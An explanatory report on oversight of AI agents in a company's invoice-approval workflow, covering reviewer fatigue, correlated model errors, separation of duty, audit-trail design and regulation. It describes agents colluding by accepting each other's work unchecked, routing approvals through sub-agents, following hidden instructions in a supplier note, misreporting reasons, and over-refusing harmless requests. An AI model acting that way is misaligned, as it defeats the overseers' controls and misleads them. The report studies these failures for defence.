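Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That rate could be reasonable, since most commands are safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. It replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

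The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated check that replaces most of the requests. An accountant who is accountable for each payment would probably do better than the testers. But she also handles long runs of routine requests, where the testers did worst.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the actions that overreached. For example, 11 of 34 let the agent buy a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested.

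An agent's recommendation can make careful review harder because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggestions labelled as AI-generated. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A payment screen creates the same problem if approval takes one click but every refusal requires a written reason.

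People don't always defer to AI, however. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both the general public and a sample from the US Military Academy rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. In an accounts department, rejecting correct advice would mean late payments to honest suppliers.

A second person can have the same weaknesses as the first at the same time. If user 5 is rushing through payments at the end of the month, user 6 probably is too. User 6 may also read less carefully because she can see that user 5 has already approved.

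### Fewer requests, chosen by consequence

Suppose 400 invoices arrive each day and user 5 has three hours to review them, or 27 seconds for each. If the workflow uses fixed rules to pay the small invoices that match the order and the supplier file, and 40 remain for her to review, she has four and a half minutes for each.

Reducing the number of requests isn't enough by itself. Some of Yan's participants set standing rules, such as "always ask before spending money", which cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9. But they approved 66.8% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about, and the system blocked less overreach overall. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the difficult decisions still came back to them. Yan added some participants to this group after the initial random assignment, which makes the comparison less certain.

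The kind of request also seems to affect how often people reject it. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans contain more to disagree with, but people also seem to read them more carefully.

The company should therefore send user 5 the payments where a mistake would be most costly or hardest to reverse, such as large payments, first payments to a new account, and invoices that don't match the order. Ranking by amount alone would miss a large payment split into small pieces. In tests from *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), this kind of attack always succeeded when nothing limited the total and never succeeded when a limit applied.

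### Evidence instead of a summary

A reviewer also needs to see the right information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by finding out how the agent made the file.

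Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, using one of four screens. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
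| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more of the facts. Linking the steps may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Both detailed screens took longer than the 27 seconds that user 5 would have for each of 400 invoices, and participants found them more demanding. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Real reviewers may do worse, because bad payments are much rarer in practice than in the study and reviewers have less reason to expect one.

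For the laptop payment, the screen should show the order, the invoice, the two signatures and the account in the supplier file, with any differences marked. The agent's recommendation could appear after user 5 has decided. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI's advice when they decided first. The same research suggests that an explanation helps when it is easy to check, so the claim "the goods have arrived" should link to the signed delivery note. The company could also hide user 5's decision from user 6 until user 6 has decided.

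### Planting errors to test reviewers

A reviewer who never rejects anything might be careless, or might have seen only payments that deserved approval. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists review time and the shares of proposals edited and rejected as evidence of whether reviewers actually check what they approve. It also describes a more direct test, in which the company plants proposals with serious errors and blocks them from taking effect.

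For example, the company could give user 5 two fake payments a week to review, some with a changed account number and others with a duplicate invoice. The errors would have to vary, or she would learn to recognise the tests. The payment service would never send these payments to the bank, even if she approved them. If she missed 10 of 100 in a year, her true miss rate would probably be between 5% and 18%. If she missed many of them, the company should first check whether she has too many payments to review.

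### Two accounts, one model

Suppose the company replaces users 5 and 6 with two agents that use the accounts "reviewer-1" and "reviewer-2". The separation rule accepts both approvals because they come from different accounts. But if both agents run the same model with the same instructions, they may make the same mistake on the same invoice.

An agent might arrange the second approval of its own request. Jing cites an industry analysis for the claim that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests "by routing through each other". For instance, a payment agent could start a sub-agent with a separate account and ask it to approve the payment.

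Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company made the same errors more often, as did more accurate models.

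Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, especially related ones, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. A reviewing agent could likewise approve a misread invoice because it would have misread the invoice the same way.

Adding more models soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes from the number of models k and the average correlation φ between their errors:

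n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Some of the questions were ambiguous, and most of the models are now old. But newer models may share even more errors, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models have more errors in common.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested something closer to document review by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the model that had written the pieces found 56 errors. A second review by the same model found 8 more, while a second review by a different model found 29 more. The different model may simply have been a better reviewer, since two reviews by that model did almost as well as the mixed pair. The results also varied a lot between runs, and software decided which errors counted as found.

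### How much does the second reviewer add?

Let m be the share of bad payments that the first reviewer misses, and q the share of those that the second reviewer also misses. Both reviewers then approve m × q of the bad payments. In the table, each reviewer misses 10% of the bad payments.

| How the errors are related | q | Bad payments that both approve |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 1% |
| Correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's panel | 45% | 4.5% |
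| Assumed overlap | 60% | 6% |
| Identical errors | 100% | 10% |

One reviewer would approve 100 of 1,000 bad payments. An independent second reviewer would stop 90 of those 100, but one whose misses overlap with the first reviewer's as assumed would stop only 40. The second row uses the formula m² + φm(1 − m), which applies when both reviewers have the same miss rate, m.

The assumed 60% is a value for q, the share of the first reviewer's missed errors that the second reviewer also misses. The figure from Kim and colleagues instead measures how often two wrong answers match. In Song's experiment, q was 69% when a different model did the second review and 91% when the same model did. Those reviewers missed most errors, so q might be lower for two reviewers who each miss only 10%. A company can estimate its own q by giving both reviewers the same payments with planted errors.

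### Agents that learn to accept each other's work

The premise that reviewers won't readily collude can also fail, even if no agent intends to deceive anyone. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two agents each complete a task and then check the other's work. An agent may accept the other's work only after reading the complete work log, but the log is too long to send, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject the work.

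After each round, the agents learn whether their verdict matched the work's actual quality. The work is correct 87% of the time and a matching verdict earns 10 points, so accepting without the log earns 8.7 points on average, while following the rule earns 1.3. In an earlier study of this game, agents came to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs across ten models.

The same could happen with invoices. Suppose an approval agent has to reject any payment that lacks a countersignature. Most invoices without one are genuine, so if the company keeps telling the agent that its rejections were unnecessary, the agent may learn to ignore the rule. The company should instead judge the agent by whether it had the required evidence.

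Luo and colleagues trained a model with rewards of this kind. Before training, both agents accepted work without the log in 65.0% of rounds. Training cut this to 1.0%, with no detectable drop in performance on their own tasks. A company that can't retrain its model can have the payment service check for the countersignature, so the agent can't waive it.

### Separation of duty by group

The purchase-order rules can do more than require two different accounts. *On the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with Class-Independent Constraints* (Crampton, Gagarin and colleagues, 2015) sorts users into groups and lets a rule require that two steps go to the same group or to different groups. "Class-independent" means the rule depends only on whether the groups match, not on which groups they are. Earlier work used such a rule to require both signatures for the goods to come from the same department.

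The company could apply these existing constraints to agents by grouping approvers in three ways: by the model they run, by the organisation or team that operates them, and by the person responsible for them. For the two payment approvals, steps 6 and 7, it could then require any or all of these:

- model(π(s₆)) ≠ model(π(s₇))
- operator(π(s₆)) ≠ operator(π(s₇))
- owner(π(s₆)) ≠ owner(π(s₇))

As before, π(s) is whoever does step s. Suppose three agents are available:

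| Agent | Model | Operator | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | The company | User 6 |
| B | X | A contractor | User 7 |
| C | Y | A contractor | User 7 |

Suppose agents A and B run the same model, and B and C have the same contractor, operator and owner. Only the pair A and C satisfies all three rules, so if A is unavailable, no pair of agents can approve the payment. The system has to include these rules when it checks whether a run can finish.

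The groups need to include people too. If each person counts as her own owner, user 6 can't approve a payment together with agent A. The rule that different people must create and approve a payment should also compare owners. Otherwise, user 4 could create a payment and have her own agent approve it.

Crampton and colleagues' efficient method requires nested groups, such as teams within departments. Grouping agents by model and by owner doesn't produce nested groups, since one person can own agents that run different models, and agents with different owners can run the same model. Karapetyan and Gutin's general solvers don't have this requirement.

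The rules are only as reliable as the labels. Two products with different names may run the same model, and a supplier may change the model without telling its customers. Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

Even with correct labels, the rules can't guarantee that the agents make different mistakes. Two different models can accept the same forged delivery note or follow the same outdated procedure. Using a different model doesn't prevent collusion either. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that collusion often returned after a different model replaced one of two colluding agents.

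### What agents do better

Agent reviewers don't get tired. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, and the rate did not change with session length. But agents can still be inconsistent, as Jing's repeated tests showed.

An agent can also read all 400 invoices each day at little cost, including small ones that a person would only sample. But when the agent reviews every invoice, an attacker who finds wording that fools it can use that wording on many of them.

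Agents also refuse legitimate requests. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, models refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, or about 2% excluding cases affected by a flaw in the test. Even at 2%, an agent reviewing 400 legitimate invoices a day would put eight of them on hold.

Adding a person to an agent doesn't automatically improve the result. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which doctors working with AI made better diagnoses than doctors using conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Anthropic's results suggest a similar problem, since testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that its automated check missed. A person adds more by checking something the agent can't, such as by calling the supplier or looking at the laptops.

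### Which payments need a person?

The value of a second review depends on the amount at risk. Suppose 0.2% of payments are bad, the first reviewer misses 10% of those, and a bad payment loses the whole amount. With the assumed overlap, the second reviewer catches 40% of what the first missed. For the $18,000 laptop payment, the second review then saves on average

0.002 × 0.10 × 0.40 × $18,000 = $1.44

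If the second reviewer is a person whose three minutes cost $2, the review costs more than it saves. If the two reviewers' errors were independent, the review would save $3.24 and be worth the money. An agent's review that costs five cents would pay for itself on any payment above $625, even with the overlap in errors. These rates are invented, and a company would have to replace them with its own, but they show why independence matters most for mid-sized payments.

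| Payment | All-agent approval | Mixed approval | All-human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 to a known supplier | Reasonable if fixed checks pass and people test a sample | A person sees only mismatches | Likely to produce too many requests to read properly |
| $18,000 for the laptops | Risky, because both agents may miss the same error | Probably the best choice, if the person checks the source evidence | Works if both people have enough time |
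| $1 million | Too much to lose from one shared error | An agent can add a check, but one person is too few | Two people should check independently |

On the same assumptions, a second review of the $1 million payment saves $80, much more than three minutes of a reviewer's time costs. Anthropic also recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems, even though its automated check did far better than the testers.

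An employee still needs to check new suppliers and changed bank accounts, whatever the invoice amount, because an attacker might send a small first invoice to get a fraudulent account into the supplier file.

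## What must the audit trail record, and what do regulations require?

When a bad payment gets past every reviewer, the company has to find out how it happened, and for that it depends on records made at the time. The classic audit record holds six facts about each change. Suppose user 4 lowers the laptop payment because the supplier had agreed to waive a $200 delivery charge:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
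| Who | User 4 |
| What | Changed the amount of the laptop payment |
| When | 10:12 on 3 June |
| Old value | $18,000 |
| New value | $17,800 |
| Reason | Supplier waived the delivery charge |

The software fills in every field except the reason, which user 4 types. Each entry keeps the old value, so an auditor can work backwards from the final payment to reconstruct any earlier version.

Now suppose the invoice agent finds the supplier's email about the delivery charge and makes the change for user 4. The classic entry has room for only one of their names, and no field for what the agent read. A fuller version of the same entry could look like this:

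| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Acting program | Invoice agent, under its own account |
| Person represented | User 4, under a grant for one payment on this order, valid until 10:15 |
| Agent and model | Agent software 3.2; the model version that the supplier's service returned |
| Instructions and policy | Agent instructions, version 8; payment rules, version 12 |
| Documents read | Order, version 3; invoice, version 1; supplier's email of 2 June; a hash of each |
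| Proposed action | 10:04, change the amount from $18,000 to $17,800 |
| Rule applied | A changed amount needs a payment approver; the gate held the action |
| Approval | User 5 at 10:11, with a hash of the order, invoice and email on her screen |
| Executed action | 10:12, amount changed from $18,000 to $17,800 |
| Reason given by the agent | Supplier waived the delivery charge |

The list of documents is probably the most useful addition. In the consulting-invoice example, the agent followed a payment procedure that had been out of date since October 2024. The list would let the company search for every invoice for which an agent had read the old version, instead of rechecking all the invoices since then.

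The audit trail needs separate fields for the proposed and executed actions because software can hold, change or lose an action between proposal and execution. It also needs entries for refused proposals. Twenty refused attempts to change a supplier's bank account may be the first sign of an attack, and a log of completed actions would omit them.

An auditor can't rely on rerunning the agent in place of the record, because the models in Jing's tests often gave different answers to the same case. The model may also have changed since the original run. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that a supplier can change a hosted model's weights, system prompts and safety layers on its own schedule. The log can hold only the version name the supplier provides, so it would not show a change made under the same name. Running the same set of test invoices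 every week might reveal such a change.

### How a hash chain exposes edits

All this detail is poor evidence if somebody can edit it unnoticed. A hash chain makes edits visible by including the previous entry's hash in each new one. If H is the hash function and e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the contents of three entries, the software calculates:

- h₁ = H(e₁)
- h₂ = H(e₂, h₁)
- h₃ = H(e₃, h₂)

The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

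| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, agent creates a payment of $18,000 | None | 5b1c |
| 2 | 10:12, agent changes it to $17,800 | 5b1c | e07a |
| 3 | 10:20, user 5 approves the payment | e07a | 29f4 |

Suppose a thief diverts $2,000 and edits entry 2 to read $19,800, so that the books match the bank statement. The edited entry's hash is now, say, c3d8, but entry 3 still contains e07a. Deleting entry 2 would also leave entry 3 with a hash that matches no entry.

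A thief who controls the whole log can get around this by recalculating every later hash. She can also delete the last entry, which leaves a shorter chain with no errors. The company can detect both by regularly sending the latest hash to someone outside, such as its auditor. If the auditor holds 29f4, a rewritten chain will end in a different value. Shah and Kathrotia describe the Agent Flight Recorder, a system that can publish such hashes on a public ledger. In tests on synthetic data, it detected edited, deleted and reordered entries, but its design doesn't cover an operator who can rewrite the store.

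A hash chain can't prove that an entry was true or that the log is complete. If the agent misread the email and the supplier never waived the charge, the chain preserves the mistake. Somebody who pays the supplier through the bank's website leaves no entry in the log, and the hashes still match.

### Entries that never reach the log

Entries can also be lost by accident. Jing's log was an ordinary file that programs appended to, and when several wrote at once, some records disappeared without an error message.

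| Programs writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Another 12 lines were incomplete. The program that read the log silently skipped malformed lines, so nobody would have noticed the damage without a separate check that counted them.

In Jing's main tests, where actions ran one after another, the log captured every step. A company that tests its log with one agent could therefore miss the fault, and then lose almost a third of the records when eight agents work at month-end. Jing fixed the fault by making each program lock the file, write its record in one operation and wait until the disk had stored it. No records were lost in five repeated tests at each level, although each write took about 4.5 times as long. A few extra milliseconds would hardly matter for invoices, and a standard database already handles simultaneous writes.

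A hash chain wouldn't reliably reveal these losses, because an entry lost before the next one records its hash leaves no gap in the chain. Serial numbers would help if a separate counter issued them before each write. For payments, the safest order is to store the log entry first and have the payment service refuse to contact the bank until the entry exists. Someone should still compare the log with the bank statement, because none of the other checks can find payments made outside the system.

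Searching the log also has to stay fast if the software consults it before each action. With 50,000 lines, Jing's system originally took 164 milliseconds to find a new approval and 676 milliseconds to find the oldest one. Reading the file from the end cut the time to under one millisecond for a new approval, but only to 228 milliseconds for the oldest. Jing notes that an attacker could slow the system down by repeatedly asking for very old approvals.

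### What happened between the actions

Even a complete log of actions can miss the cause of a bad payment. Suppose an agent's work on the laptop order goes like this:

1. It reads a long invoice that contains a false statement about the supplier's payment terms.
2. The text it is working from grows too long, so the software summarises it and drops user 4's instruction to wait for the countersignature.
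3. The agent saves the false payment terms to its long-term memory.
4. A week later, in another task, it retrieves them and pays a second invoice early.

A log of tool calls would show a normal payment at step 4. Shah and Kathrotia's state-transfer auditing adds a record whenever the software around the model moves information from one place to another. They identify eight transfers: reading outside material, assembling the model's working text, shortening that text, writing to memory, merging memories, acting, restoring an earlier state, and passing work to a sub-agent. Each record contains hashes and labels for the inputs and outputs, the checks that ran, and any approval, including how many times the agent has used it. An auditor could follow these records from the early payment back to the first invoice.

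Shah and Kathrotia tested the method on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a planted fault.

| What the log recorded | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard activity trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfers, with fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfers, with all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

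The standard trace raised so many false alarms because it had no durable record of approvals, so legitimate privileged actions looked suspicious. The fixed checks missed only cases where a summary dropped a constraint that contained no exact identifier. Detecting those cases requires a model, which a malicious document might also mislead.

Shah and Kathrotia chose both the faults and the fields, so the high scores mainly show that these fields are enough to find these faults. The comparison between fields is more informative. When they removed the links between each piece of text and its sources, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. Removing the details of approvals and restored states instead reduced it to 65.0%.

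The records averaged 524 bytes, and most took about 12 to 22 microseconds to write, so storage space and speed are no reason to leave them out. But the software has to attach the source labels itself. In an earlier study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, planting a single line in a tool's output defeated a simple check of the text's source in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

### Why the agent's reason is weak evidence

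The last field of the fuller entry gives the agent's reason for the change. The model generates this reason in the same way as any other text, even though it looks like one user 4 would have typed. Drapeau notes that such an explanation is not automatically a faithful trace of the computation behind the decision. Shah and Kathrotia have ordinary software write every record because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

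Suppose the invoice also contained a hidden instruction to lower the amount. The agent might have followed that instruction and then cited the email as the most plausible justification available. The log would show that the agent read both documents, but not which one caused it to lower the amount. An investigator could rerun the agent several times without the email, then several times without the hidden text. If it still lowered the amount without the email, the stated reason would look doubtful. This is only indirect evidence, and it is weaker if the model's supplier has changed the model since.

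People also give reasons that aren't their real ones. For approving the payment, though, whether the supplier waived the charge matters more than why the model proposed the change, and User 5 can check the email for a waiver.

### The log as a second copy of the documents

An investigator would like the log to contain everything the agent read. That would include the laptop contract and its confidential 22% discount, which IT staff without access to the contract may be able to read in the log. The log might also keep employees' bank details from expense claims long after the company has deleted the claims.

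Shah and Kathrotia address this by putting identifiers and keyed hashes in the log and keeping the full text in a separate store that is encrypted or has its own access list. The hashes need a key because short values are easy to guess. If the log held a plain hash of the discount, an employee could hash every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and find that 22 matches. With a keyed hash, she would also need the secret key.

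Separate storage also makes deletion easier. The chain includes only the hash of a document, so the company can delete the document at the end of its retention period without breaking the chain. An auditor could still see which payments had relied on the document, but could no longer read it. Deletion is harder when agents have long-term memory, because auditors can trace a memory only if the conversation it came from stays on file for as long as the memory exists.

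Screenshots are harder to protect. An agent that works through a web browser may need them as evidence of what the page displayed, but they can also capture unrelated information on the page. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand transfers produce about half a megabyte of text records, but hundreds of megabytes or gigabytes of full screenshots. Cropping the images and blacking out personal data before storage reduces the volume stored and the exposure of personal data.

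### Which rules are binding?

No general law prescribes the fuller entry above. Several laws require parts of it for certain kinds of record, and some of the texts that companies discuss most are still drafts. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Text | Status | Does it cover the laptop order? |
|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Binding US regulation | No, only records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires or receives |
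| Securities Exchange Act, section 13(b); Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 404 | Binding US law | Yes, if the company's shares trade on a US exchange |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding EU law | Not if the supplier is a company |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Binding, but most apply from 2 December 2027 | Normally not |
| EU GMP Annex 11 | Guidance that inspectors use | No, only computer systems in drug manufacturing |
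| EU GMP Annex 22 | Draft | No, only AI in drug manufacturing |

### US rules for drug records

Part 11 sets the conditions under which the FDA accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper. eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), the US government's online text, dates most of it to March 1997. A laptop order falls outside it, but if the company made medicines, its production instructions and laboratory results would be covered. The section reproduced in eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* requires controls that protect the authenticity and integrity of such records. For a document workflow, the main duties in Part 11 are these:

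- The software enforces the permitted order of steps, where that is appropriate.
- It checks that only authorised people can use the system, sign a record, alter it or perform the operation at hand.
- It keeps a secure, time-stamped audit trail of entries and actions that create, change or delete records. A change may not hide the earlier value, and the company has to keep the trail for at least as long as the record itself.
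- Each signature shows the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. The software links it to its record so that nobody can move it to another one.

Part 11 leaves out one of the six classic fields, the reason. Its EU counterpart, Annex 11, calls for a documented reason when someone changes or deletes relevant data.

An agent can't sign under Part 11, because the regulation treats an electronic signature as the equivalent of an individual's handwritten one, and each signature belongs to one person. The agent also can't sign for user 5 with her login, because only she may use it. Part 11 also requires written policies that hold people accountable for actions under their signatures (GPO, 2014). An agent could prepare a production record and send it to the right reviewer, but a person would have to sign it.

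According to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), the FDA uses discretion in enforcing some of the Part 11 provisions on validation, audit trails, copying and retention. That discretion doesn't extend to the underlying rules that require the records, so a company with unreliable records can still be in breach. Drapeau reports an April 2026 warning letter in which the FDA objected to AI-generated specifications and production records that a manufacturer had used without adequate review by its quality unit. The FDA relied on an older rule about the quality unit's duties rather than a new law on AI.

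### Financial records

The laws most likely to affect the laptop payment cover bookkeeping and internal controls, and don't mention software logs. Section 13(b) of the Securities Exchange Act requires companies with publicly traded securities to keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail, and to maintain internal controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions and access to assets follow management's authorisation. It also forbids anyone to knowingly circumvent those controls, which could apply to an employee who splits an order to avoid a second signature. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to assess its controls over financial reporting every year, and at many larger companies the outside auditor also gives an opinion on them.

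The company can choose how to meet these duties, but it must be able to show that its controls worked. Auditors traditionally test a fixed automated control on very few transactions, because unchanged software that blocks one unapproved payment will block the next. They examine a larger sample when a control depends on a person. A policy gate can be tested on a few transactions, but an agent that decides whether an invoice looks genuine is more like a person, since it may answer differently next time. If the same agent also enforces the fixed rules, the auditor can't rely on a small sample for either task. Keeping fixed rules outside the model therefore makes them easier to audit, in addition to the security benefits.

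Better records also don't determine who is responsible for a fault. Shah and Kathrotia distinguish between finding the step that caused a fault and assigning legal or organisational responsibility for it. In the laptop example, the company's managers remain responsible for its controls even if the log shows that the model made the mistake.

### Decisions about people

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

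Article 22 doesn't apply to paying a company for laptops, and refusing a $40 taxi claim probably isn't significant enough to fall under it. But a workflow that rejects job applications or loan requests could easily be covered, even if it uses the same approval software as the laptop order.

Adding a person who clicks "approve" may not take the workflow outside Article 22. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. An agent that only "recommends" refusing a loan could therefore also be making an automated decision. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that the human reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. A company would therefore want its log to show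 what the reviewer saw, how long the review took and how often the reviewer disagreed with the agent. The European Commission proposed a new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, so companies should check the text in force before relying on one of its exceptions.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main logging and oversight duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and both the provider and the company using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't list the fields that an office workflow has to record. High-risk systems must also be designed so that the people overseeing them can interpret their output, override or stop them, and stay aware of automation bias. The company using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and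 authority.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education and credit assessment, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

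Whether a document workflow is high-risk depends on what it decides, and the software behind it may be identical:

| Workflow | Likely class | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Paying the laptop supplier | Not high-risk | Annex III doesn't list purchasing |
| Ranking job applications | High-risk | Annex III lists recruitment |
| Assessing a person's loan application | High-risk | Annex III lists creditworthiness |
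| Sorting incoming applications by document type | Probably exempt | This is a narrow procedural task, if it involves no profiling |
| Sending each invoice to the clerk with the best record | Possibly high-risk | Annex III lists allocating work by individual behaviour |

A company could easily overlook the last case. An agent that picks "the next available approver" is only routing a document, but if it learns that user 6 is slow and avoids her, it is assigning work based on her behaviour.

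Some other parts of the Act already apply. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, providers of older systems that generate text, images or sound had until 2 December 2026 to meet the Act's transparency rules for such content. The duty falls on the system's maker, not on a company that uses the system to draft a purchase order.

### The draft that would exclude language models

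Drug manufacturers in the EU follow guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). *Annex 22*, a draft from July 2025, would add rules on AI. Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, an international association of inspection authorities. It covers only models that don't change during use and always give the same output for the same input. It excludes generative AI and large language models, which it says "should not be used in critical GMP applications". An application is critical if it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

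Under this wording, an agent could not decide whether to release a batch of medicine. It might help with less important documents, provided a qualified person was responsible for checking that its output was suitable. The boundary would be hard to draw for routing, because even an agent that only forwards production records could affect product quality if it bypassed a required reviewer. Drapeau notes that the word "agent" doesn't appear in the draft, so a company would have to classify its agent by how the model behaves.

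The draft allows a company to test some models less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The company must then monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process, and keep records of the reviews. In some cases this could mean checking every output.

In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a case in which checking each output wasn't enough. A client used an AI tool to classify the risk of manufacturing problems, and the quality team approved each classification. A later review found that the tool had always rated problems at one site as medium or low risk. It had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, so the words it associated with high risk never appeared. Each classification looked plausible on its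 own, and the pattern emerged only when somebody compared several months of results. An audit trail therefore needs fields that allow such comparisons, including the site and the model version, and somebody has to compare the results.

The consultation on Annex 22, the draft on AI, closed in October 2025. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* also covered revisions of the chapter on documentation and of Annex 11, which would strengthen controls on audit trails and electronic signatures. The Annex 22 draft drew about 1,300 comments, according to notes that EMA (2026) published in February, and industry groups asked to be allowed to use language models even in critical applications if a sound risk framework supported it. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports from an April conference that many respondents opposed a categorical ban on particular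 technologies.

EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather evidence on a risk-based approach. The workshop page, *Good manufacturing practice*, includes questions about how reliably guardrails can catch fabricated data, what should happen when they fail, and whether some critical decisions should stay off limits whatever the safeguards. Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that the regulators may relax the exclusion, but he presents this as his own reading, and EMA has announced no such decision.

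The timetable has slipped as well. In February EMA expected to publish the final text by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give early 2027. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the Commission. Annex 22, including its exclusion of language models from critical work, was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026.
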